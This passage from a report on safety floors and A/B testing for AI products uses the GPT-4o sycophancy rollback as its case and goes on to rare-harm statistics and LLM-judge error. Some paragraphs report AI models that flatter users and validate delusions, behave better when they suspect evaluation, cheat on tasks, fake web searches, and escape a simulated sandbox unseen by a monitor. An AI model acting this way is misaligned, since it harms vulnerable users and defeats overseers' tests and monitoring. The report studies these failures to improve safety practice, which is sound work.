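2. Long conversations between the model and in-house experts, which the company calls "vibe checks". The experts compare the model's behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.
3. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. The most advanced models go through further tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks.
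4. An A/B test on a small number of users, which recorded their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

So OpenAI already had safety floors, but for other harms. It also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, mainly to track progress rather than to decide on launches. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

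The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to these results than to the testers' impressions and launched the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that draws on interviews with current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The standout was a version staff came to call HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in exaggerated language.

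The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts also differ on whether the vibe check came before or after the A/B test. In both, OpenAI knew of the doubts when it decided to launch.

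The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

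In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block future launches. It would rely on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. According to the *Times*, OpenAI's teams found that HH's training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The A/B test also measured what users liked, so it favoured the same fault, and more users would only have made that measurement more precise.

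Users coming back every day is also a doubtful sign that a chatbot is doing them good. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but a company still shouldn't treat a rise in use as evidence of safety.

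### Which floor would have stopped it

HH had passed OpenAI's existing safety evaluations, so stricter limits on helping malicious users would probably have made no difference. A floor on sycophancy might have. For example, OpenAI could have collected 500 conversations in which a user holds a false belief, proposes a reckless plan or shows signs of delusion, and required that the model endorse the belief or plan in at most 2% of them. (Both numbers are invented.)

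OpenAI could have set this floor before April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour, but the company had not yet made avoiding it a condition of launch.

Choosing the limit would have been harder. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* gives a sycophancy score for HH or for the version before it, so outsiders can't tell what limit, if any, would have separated the two. A test made up of single messages would probably have caught the praise for the soggy cereal cafe, but it could have missed a model that gives in gradually over hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged later in 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Nina Vasan, who directs a laboratory at Stanford, found that even the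 safer GPT-5 failed to detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

OpenAI could also have set a different kind of floor by making Model Behavior's approval a condition of launch. This wouldn't have required anyone to name the harm in advance, and given what the team reportedly thought of HH, it would have stopped the launch. But such a rule could also block acceptable versions. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers dislike a version that later turns out to be fine, and if every remark that a model feels "slightly off" can stop a launch, OpenAI may launch few versions.

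The promise to block launches on qualitative signals leaves open whose doubts count and how to resolve them. A workable rule, which is this report's proposal and not a description of OpenAI's practice, would name the reviewers beforehand and have them record their verdicts before they see the A/B results. An objection would stop the launch until the team had turned it into a test. For example, if the reviewers find a model too eager to validate people, the team writes a few hundred conversations in which validation would be wrong and measures how the new and current versions respond. The launch goes ahead only if the new version meets the limit. This would take a few days, and the company could reuse each test on later versions.

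### When the control fails

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that had presumably been the control in the A/B test, since it was in use before HH. But GG was also too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and the *Times* counts GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August, the company replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

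An ordinary A/B test doesn't solve this problem, because if the new version loses, the company keeps the control even if the control is unsafe. With a safety floor, the company must also withdraw a control that fails to meet it. The order of the steps below follows from the definition of a floor and is, again, a proposal.

If another version meets the safety floor, the company should give it to everyone, even if it solves fewer problems. Running an A/B test first would leave half the customers on a version the company knows to be unsafe. The company can still test later improvements, with the safe version as the new control. The safe version may be an older one. For OpenAI, returning to an older version would have meant giving up some of GG's gains in mathematics for a while.

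If no version passes, the company has to limit what the failing one does. The boiler company could send every message that mentions gas straight to a member of staff. A temporary change to the system prompt may also help, as OpenAI's did on the Sunday night, but the company should test the changed prompt against the floor before relying on it. If neither measure is enough, the remaining option is to switch off the feature. Switching off a service that people depend on can also cause harm, and in that case the least bad option is to keep the safest version available for a fixed period while the company repairs it. The company should record this as an exception to the floor, with a deadline and a named person responsible, so that the failing version doesn't become the standard for the next test.

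### How small permitted losses add up

A company might hope to manage without a floor by setting a very tight guardrail. But small permitted losses accumulate, because the winner of each test becomes the control in the next. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1.00% of conversations, and each launch may raise that rate by up to 2% of its previous value. One launch can take it to 1.02%, and another to 1.0404%. After $n$ launches, the rate can be as high as

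$$1.00\%\times1.02^{\,n}$$

Twenty launches can take it to about 1.49%, and 35 can double it, with every launch inside the limit.

Each rise is also too small to detect. By the earlier sample-size formula, a test would need nearly four million users per arm to detect a rise from 1.00% to 1.02%. Fewer than 10,000 per arm would be enough to detect the whole rise from 1.00% to 1.49%, but no test in the series compares the twentieth version with the original.

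The support company's guardrail has this weakness, although it looks strict. With 38,400 users per arm, the 95% interval for the rise in complaints extends 0.2 points on either side of the estimate, so a new prompt stays within the 0.3-point margin if the measured rise is less than 0.1 points. A prompt that truly adds 0.1 points will pass about half the time. Twenty launches that each add 0.1 points would raise complaints from 2% to 4%.

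Real changes don't all make a model worse, and random changes would partly cancel out. A steady drift is more likely when users reward the harm. If people like flattery and a company keeps choosing the version they like best, each choice makes the model more flattering. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates suggests that ChatGPT's sycophancy had built up over more than one launch. A rule that HH must be no more sycophantic than GG would have used an already sycophantic model as its standard.

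In the invented example, a floor of 1.2% stops the drift at the tenth launch, when the rate would reach 1.22%. The company can detect the drift sooner by also comparing each new version with a fixed reference, such as the version in use at the start of the year, on the same stored conversations. The floor must not drift either. If managers raise the limit to 1.3% because a promising version fails at 1.25%, the limit has become relative again. A company may have good reasons to change a floor, but it should decide on that separately, when no launch depends on the answer.

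### Veto, review or penalty

Under an absolute veto, a version that breaches a floor doesn't launch, however good its other results are. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published two systems that treat breaches more leniently. Both use AI agents to design and test changes to the company's recommendations. The limits in these systems apply to guardrail metrics, but a company could treat a safety limit in the same way.

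The system in *AgentX* (2026) escalates most breaches to a person. It combines several business objectives into one score for long-term value, so a fall in a single metric doesn't automatically stop a change. Reviewers can approve a change that causes a moderate deterioration if the gain is large enough, and only a severe deterioration triggers a hard block.

The argument for this design is that strict vetoes reject too many good changes. Online data are noisy, so a harmless change can breach a threshold by chance. If an experiment has ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a veto on any breach will stop about 40% of harmless changes. That is a serious loss for a system that turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks. Reviewers can also recognise when a breach comes from a logging fault or an unusual week, whereas a strict veto would block the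 change anyway.

The GPT-4o launch shows how such a review can go wrong. People with relevant expertise raised a concern, but others decided that good results from users outweighed it. Allowing exceptions for changes with large gains risks the same outcome, because the versions that please users most will have the best case for an exception. AgentX's hard block doesn't solve this, since it responds to severe deterioration rather than the level of harm, so a series of moderate deteriorations could pass one at a time.

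The other system uses a penalty. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, give each tested version a score:

$$U=\sum_{j}w_j\,\rho_j\Delta y_j-\lambda\sum_{k}w_k\max(0,\,-\rho_k\Delta y_k)$$

The first sum covers the core metrics and the second covers the guardrails. In both, $\Delta y$ is the measured change in a metric, where positive is better, and $w$ is the metric's importance. The confidence weight $\rho$, between 0 and 1, shrinks noisy results. The penalty strength $\lambda$ determines how much a guardrail loss counts against a gain.

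Suppose the new boiler prompt raises the share of problems solved by 3 points and lowers the share of safe answers by 0.3 points. With $\lambda=5$, all importance weights at 1 and full confidence in both results, the score is $3-5\times0.3=1.5$, so the formula favours the new prompt. Raising $\lambda$ to 11 would make the score negative, but for any value of $\lambda$, a large enough gain in problems solved would outweigh the loss of safety.

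A score has advantages. It treats every version alike, can rank dozens of candidates, and makes explicit how much benefit offsets a given amount of harm, so people can debate that tradeoff. It also avoids a floor's sharp cutoff. With a 1% limit on the harm rate, a version at 0.99% passes and one at 1.01% fails, even if the second would help many more people.

This formula is unsuitable for serious harms for two reasons. First, the confidence weight reduces the penalty when the evidence is weak, as it nearly always is for rare harms. If the confidence weight for the safety result is 0.2, the penalty in the boiler example falls from 1.5 to 0.3. A safety rule should require more caution when the company knows less. Second, the formula gives no credit for improving a guardrail. A version that halved the rate of unsafe answers and changed nothing else would score zero, the same as leaving the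 product alone.

Jiang and colleagues use the score to guide the search for better settings, but they apply guardrails as hard constraints when they choose what to test live. In the deployment they report, the value of goods in shoppers' carts rose by 4.829% and every guardrail metric improved, so there was no guardrail loss for the gain to offset.

Whether a veto is right depends mostly on whether benefits can make up for the harm. On a shopping app, a small loss of viewing time in one section may be worth a large gain in sales elsewhere, since the same company takes the loss and gets the gain. With serious harm to users, the people who benefit are usually not the people who get hurt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's analysis in 2025 found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users, which would be about 560,000 people. A version that harmed all of them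 and slightly pleased everyone else could still have a higher weighted total.

A limit set in advance is also easier to defend under commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A reviewer considering an exception at such a time has to weigh a growth target against an uncertain harm.

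The reasonable policy is to combine all three methods, with absolute floors for a few serious harms, human review for breaches of ordinary guardrails, and a weighted score to rank the versions that remain. If a version fails a floor and the team suspects a false alarm, the team should collect new data under a rule fixed beforehand rather than ask for an exception. The list of floors has to stay short because each one adds some risk of blocking a good version by chance.

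### What a floor can miss

A safety floor covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure, which is a serious limitation. OpenAI's monitoring of live ChatGPT use also had gaps. The *Times* reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

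Companies therefore need some checks that don't start from a list of known harms. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI says each has limits. User complaints should count as a check too, since they exposed HH within two days. When a check reveals a new harm, the company can write a floor for it, which protects later users but comes too late for those already affected.

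Another objection is that developers will tune their models to the test, which can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a version's true harm rate is 1.2%, the limit is 1%, and the test allows at most 10 failures in 1,000 conversations. The version has about a 35% chance of passing by luck. If the team makes a trivial change after each failure and tries again with fresh conversations, it has about an 88% chance of passing within five attempts. A company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and requiring a wider margin on each retest. It should also keep the test conversations away from the people who train the model, or the model may learn those cases and still fail on similar ones.

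The hardest objection is that a model may behave better when it believes it is being evaluated, in which case an offline floor will measure its best behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, found signs that models suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's news report on AISI's findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

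A model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, so the 96% figure doesn't by itself show that the results are wrong. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether suspicion affects behaviour. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a company can't tell how far to adjust a safety floor.

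A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative, coming from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, but they show that awareness can distort comparisons between versions as well as absolute levels. The newer model cheated 23 points less often than the older one without the line and 46 points less often with it, so the line doubled the apparent improvement.

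A model can look less safe in an evaluation than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating a purpose for the evaluation shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An offline floor can therefore block a version that would have been safe with users, as well as pass one that wouldn't.

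A company can measure this gap for its own product by running the same test conversations unchanged, with a line saying that they are a test, and with a line stating the test's purpose. If the harm rates differ, the cautious choice is to apply the safety floor to the highest rate. Conversations drawn from real use give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do. After launch, the company should check a sample of live conversations against the same floor.

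That live check is becoming less dependable for some systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, and the technical paper behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In one experiment, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (The figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off.)

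This matters most for agents that can run code or change files, because they may be able to hide what they have done. A support chatbot does harm through the answers it sends to customers. If it tells someone to relight a boiler, the company can find that advice in the log, whether or not the model had detected signs of a test.

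## How much data it takes to detect a rare harm

A safety floor works only if the company can tell which versions meet it. The boiler company allows unsafe answers to at most 1% of messages about a gas smell. A new prompt that answers 100 such messages safely may still be over the limit, because a prompt that fails 2% of the time would also give 100 safe answers in about 13% of tests.

### The rule of three

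Suppose a harm occurs with probability $p$ for each of $n$ users, independently. The probability that a test shows no harm at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic but work backwards from the sample size. A failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled replies.

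A test that finds no harm among 1,000 users therefore puts the harm rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be 0.1%, at which more than a third of such tests would find no harm and a service with a million users would harm 1,000 of them. The test also doesn't show that the variant is as safe as the control, whose rate may be far below 0.3%. If the 1,000 observations are conversations from only 200 people, and the harm depends mostly on the person, $n$ is closer to 200 and the bound is closer to 1.5%.

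By this rule, the boiler company needs 300 gas messages with no unsafe answers to show that a prompt meets the 1% floor. But a good prompt, with a true unsafe-answer rate of 0.2%, has a 45% chance of failing this test. A fairer test uses 1,000 messages and allows up to four unsafe answers. A prompt with a true rate of 0.2% passes it about 95% of the time, and a prompt right at the 1% limit passes only 3% of the time.

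### Detecting a rise in a rare harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same analysis produced the earlier figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania, and put heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. OpenAI warns that these numbers may change materially as its methods improve. They include all users who seem to be in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT made anything worse.

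A random sample of 1,000 users would include, on average, one or two with signs of suicidal planning, and 22% of such samples would include none. So finding no harm in a test of that size provides almost no evidence about how a variant treats suicidal people.

Now suppose a company wants to know whether a variant raises the 0.15% share by a fifth, to 0.18%. The simple sample-size formula gives

$$n=\frac{16\times0.0015\times0.9985}{0.0003^2}\approx266{,}000$$

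users per arm. For a small rate $p$ and a relative rise $r$, the formula reduces to $n\approx16/(p\,r^2)$. With $r=0.2$, the control arm must contain about 400 cases, however rare the harm is. For psychosis and mania, at 0.07%, that takes about 571,000 users per arm.

With 5,500 new users a day, the support company would need 97 days to reach 266,000 users per arm. The 38,400 per arm in its plan could reliably detect only a rise of more than 50%. Even a clear rise might mean either that the variant made more users suicidal or that it made more of them willing to talk about it, so the company has to judge the replies as well as count the users.

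### When a judge does the counting

Nobody can read the conversations of half a million users, so companies generally use an LLM judge. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real cases that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. If the true rate is $\pi$, the flagged rate is

$$f=\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

If 1,500 of a million users are real cases, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so about 88% of its flags are false. OpenAI describes the same problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

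The false flags swamp the signal. When the true rate rises from 0.15% to 0.18%, the flagged rate rises only from 1.134% to 1.160%, and detecting that takes about 2.5 million users per arm. Specificity matters far more here than sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are false | Users per arm to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 266,000 |
| 90% | 99% | 88% | 2.5 million |
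| 100% | 99% | 87% | 2.1 million |
| 90% | 99.9% | 43% | 515,000 |

These figures are per user, but a judge usually evaluates one conversation at a time. If errors are independent, a 1% false-flag rate per conversation gives a user with ten conversations a nearly 10% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

### How accurate safety judges are

Published tests suggest that a judge with rates of 90% and 99% would be a good one. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven automated safety judges on Chinese questions, and the one that found the most unsafe responses caught 63.5% of them. When prompts asked the model to write its answer as an acrostic, the judges found between 0.67% and 13.81% of the unsafe responses. The judges were least reliable on that trick and a related one, which also produced the highest rates of unsafe responses.

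Other judges mainly err by flagging safe responses as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, checked an LLM judge against people on 500 responses. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, apparently because of their topic. *SARSteer* argues that such a judge can only overstate the risk, so the safety gains it reports are probably underestimates. That holds only if the judge flags safe responses equally often for every version. A prompt that leads the model to discuss suicide openly in order to help might produce more false flags than one that leads it to change the subject.

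The false-alarm rate can differ greatly between versions of one system. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared AI agents' responses with and without memory of earlier interactions, and a person checked the judge's labels on 855 pairs. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses (4.5%) from agents without memory and 112 of 678 (16.5%) from agents with memory. Memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 11 percentage points according to the human labels, but by 20 points according to the judge's.

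Ordinary support traffic would be easier for a judge to classify than these test sets, because most messages about an invoice don't resemble a crisis. But if the judge performed the same in live traffic as it did on the responses without memory, detecting the 20% rise would take more than nine million users per arm.

High agreement between an LLM judge and people is only weak evidence that the judge can measure a rare harm. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), LLM judges gave final responses the same severity score as people 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But the sample was a balanced set of only 80 examples. Even if all 80 had been safe and the judge had flagged none of them, its false-flag rate could still be almost 4%, by the rule of three. Showing a specificity of 99% takes about 300 safe examples without an error, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. A company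 should also repeat the check for each harm, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that a judge's consistency depends on what it is judging.

### Correcting for judge error

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the flagged-rate formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{f+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. The paper estimates the error rates from examples that people have labelled, and widens the confidence interval to allow for the limited number of labels.

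For a rare harm, the corrected rate is extremely sensitive to specificity. With a flagged rate of 1.134%, the corrected rate is 0.15% if specificity is 99.0%, 0.04% if it is 98.9%, and 0.26% if it is 99.1%. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled safe examples.

An error shared by both arms of an A/B test mostly cancels, but one that differs between them doesn't. Suppose the judge's specificity is 99.0% on the old prompt's conversations and 98.9% on the new one's. That difference alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the new prompt's flagged rate, nearly four times the 0.027 points that a real 20% rise in harm would add. Adding users makes this worse because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

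*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which a judge's errors reversed the comparison between two models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed equal judge error on both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The case is extreme because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Even with a better judge, though, the company should have people label examples from each variant separately and report the judge's error rates for each.

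In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against ever running significance tests on raw judge scores, because they inflate false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. The alternative is prediction-powered inference. The judge labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the analyst uses the judge's average error on that sample to correct the overall result. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the squared correlation is about 0.11 at a true rate of 0.15%.

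These methods don't remove the problem of rarity. At a true rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 1,000 human labels would contain one or two real cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several corrections in simulations with true rates from 10% to 90%. A correction that does well in that range may be nearly useless at 0.15%.

### What a smaller company can do

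A company without millions of users has to look for the harm where it is common, for example in an enriched test set, which consists mostly of risky conversations. If the current version fails on 20% of them, detecting a rise to 24% takes 1,600 conversations per version and puts nobody in danger. The same relative rise took 266,000 users per arm to detect in live traffic.

In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published results from over 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce tested every variant on the same simulated users, which makes even fairly subtle differences between versions visible.

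The company can't use an enriched set to estimate how many real users a version would harm. In one of OpenAI's sets, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. An enriched set also leaves out any kind of user nobody thought to include. Even if none of 157 simulated users had a problem, about 2% of similar people still could, however many conversations each simulated user held.

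Another option is to replay past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations up to a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply. The inputs are realistic, so the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested. A detector classified 5% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, and the rate for replayed conversations was close to that, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional test cases.

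Among harms whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The predicted sizes were less reliable, and for GPT-5.4 the replays did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, so a company should first replay its current model and check that the results match its logs.

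A company with few logs can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and predicted live rates to within a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for harms tied to agents and tools. For the boiler company, a few thousand of its own messages would probably be more useful than 100,000 public chats.

A replay can also miss failures that are rare for each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produce a harmful output only after 10,000 or more attempts. The paper addresses this by sampling from a deliberately less safe model and weighting each output by how likely the tested model is to produce it.

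Human review is most useful on the judge's flags. If reviewers remove every false flag, detecting the 20% rise takes about 296,000 users per arm instead of 2.5 million, and the reviewers check about 3,350 flagged users in each arm. Reviewers shouldn't know which version a user had. They also make mistakes. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

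Reviewers also need a random sample of the conversations the filter didn't flag. Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 past conversations as risky. Reviewers read 500 of those and find 50 with harmful replies, which suggests that about 200 of the flagged conversations, or 0.2% of the full 100,000, contain harm. They read 500 of the other 98,000 and find none. By the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, so most of the harm could be in conversations the filter passed. Some filters are also weak. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood gets worse are only about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for the model.

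Finally, the company can pool related harms into one metric. OpenAI's three groups add up to 0.37% of users if nobody is in more than one. Detecting a 20% rise in the total takes about 108,000 users per arm. But if only suicidal planning rises by 20%, detecting the change in the total takes about 655,000, far more than testing suicidal planning alone would take. Pooling helps when the harms have a common cause, such as a model that validates everything, but like an average safety score, it can hide a serious failure.

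All of these methods can miss harm that builds over many turns. A replay tests one reply, after a history that the old model wrote. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but their graders labelled only the final reply, so the result is weak evidence about gradual harm. If a model has a 0.1% chance of endorsing a delusion in each reply, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 200 replies. Simulated users can hold longer conversations, but Transluce's conversations average about 20 messages. For a product that people talk to for months, the company also needs to follow real users over time and judge each person's history as a whole.

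### Harm that an average hides

A harm can also increase sharply in a small group and barely affect the overall rate. Suppose minors are 5% of users, the harm rate is 0.15% for all users, and a new version doubles the rate for minors only. The overall rate rises to 0.1575%, and detecting that takes about 4.3 million users per arm. Detecting the doubling among minors alone takes about 15,700 of them per arm. If the new version also cut the adults' rate by 10%, the overall rate would fall, so the company would record an improvement in safety.

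Average usage figures have the same weakness. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI's first report on teenagers found that they used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. Gradual harm is most likely in that small group, whose use can't be inferred from the average.

The company should therefore choose the groups before the test, give each its own floor and test cases, and correct for the number of groups it compares. Minors also need separate tests because they may be using a different product. Since August 2026, users who say they are 13 to 17, or who the system estimates are under 18, automatically get a separate version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Results for adults don't carry over to that version. Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults still get the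 adult version, so the company has to test that version with teenagers in mind too.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, compared responses to more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found that some protections had got worse. Its testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent got an alert. A dozen accounts are too few to show that a harm is rare, but enough to show that a safeguard is unreliable. If parents got alerts 25% of the time, there would be about a 3% chance of seeing none in 12 independent attempts. This assumes that the link between the accounts was working. OpenAI replied that activation can take hours and that most of the tests probably ended before then, while Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts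 had been linked for long enough.

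## Correcting for many metrics, variants and user groups

A company that checks minors and adults separately runs two tests instead of one, and each extra test can produce a significant result by chance. Suppose an experiment records 12 independent metrics and the change affects none of them. Each metric has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing at the 5% threshold, so the probability of at least one false positive is

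$$1-0.95^{12}\approx0.46$$

About half of these false positives will look like harm. The probability of at least one false improvement is $1-0.975^{12}$, or 26%.

Variants, user groups and time windows multiply the number of comparisons. Suppose the support company compares three new prompts with the old one on 12 metrics, for all customers and for four groups of customers, after one week and after two. That makes $3\times12\times5\times2=360$ comparisons. If none of the new prompts has any effect, 18 comparisons will be significant at the 5% level on average.

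Correlation between comparisons doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it does change the probability of getting at least one. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, simulated experiments with eight metrics and no real effects. At least one metric was significant in 34% of experiments when the metrics were independent, but in only 8.9% when the correlation between them was 0.95. Since both average 0.4 false positives per experiment, the experiments with correlated metrics that have any false positives must have four or five on average. So a prompt that seems to improve five closely related metrics has hardly better evidence behind it than one that seems to improve a single metric.

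### Two error rates

A family is a set of tests that an analyst corrects together. If $R$ of its results are significant and $V$ of those are false, then

$$\text{FWER}=P(V\ge1),\qquad \text{FDR}=E\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

where the ratio counts as zero if nothing is significant. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced the second as a less strict target. They point out that the two rates are equal when no effect is real, and that the false discovery rate is smaller otherwise.

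If a search turns up 50 significant results and two are false, the other 96% are real. That error rate is fine for a team looking for ideas to test again, but less acceptable if each result leads directly to a launch, because each false one puts a useless change into the product. Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's experimentation platform, therefore recommends controlling the family-wise error rate for launch decisions.

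### Three corrections on one list

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* provides a list of p-values that is useful for comparing corrections. The previous system used one model to complete code at the cursor and another to suggest edits elsewhere. In one experiment, the team replaced both with a single model and measured 12 metrics. The table sorts the results by p-value and gives the threshold for each under three corrections, all set at 5%. "Characters kept" means characters of suggested code that users accepted and did not undo.

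| Rank | Metric | Change | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
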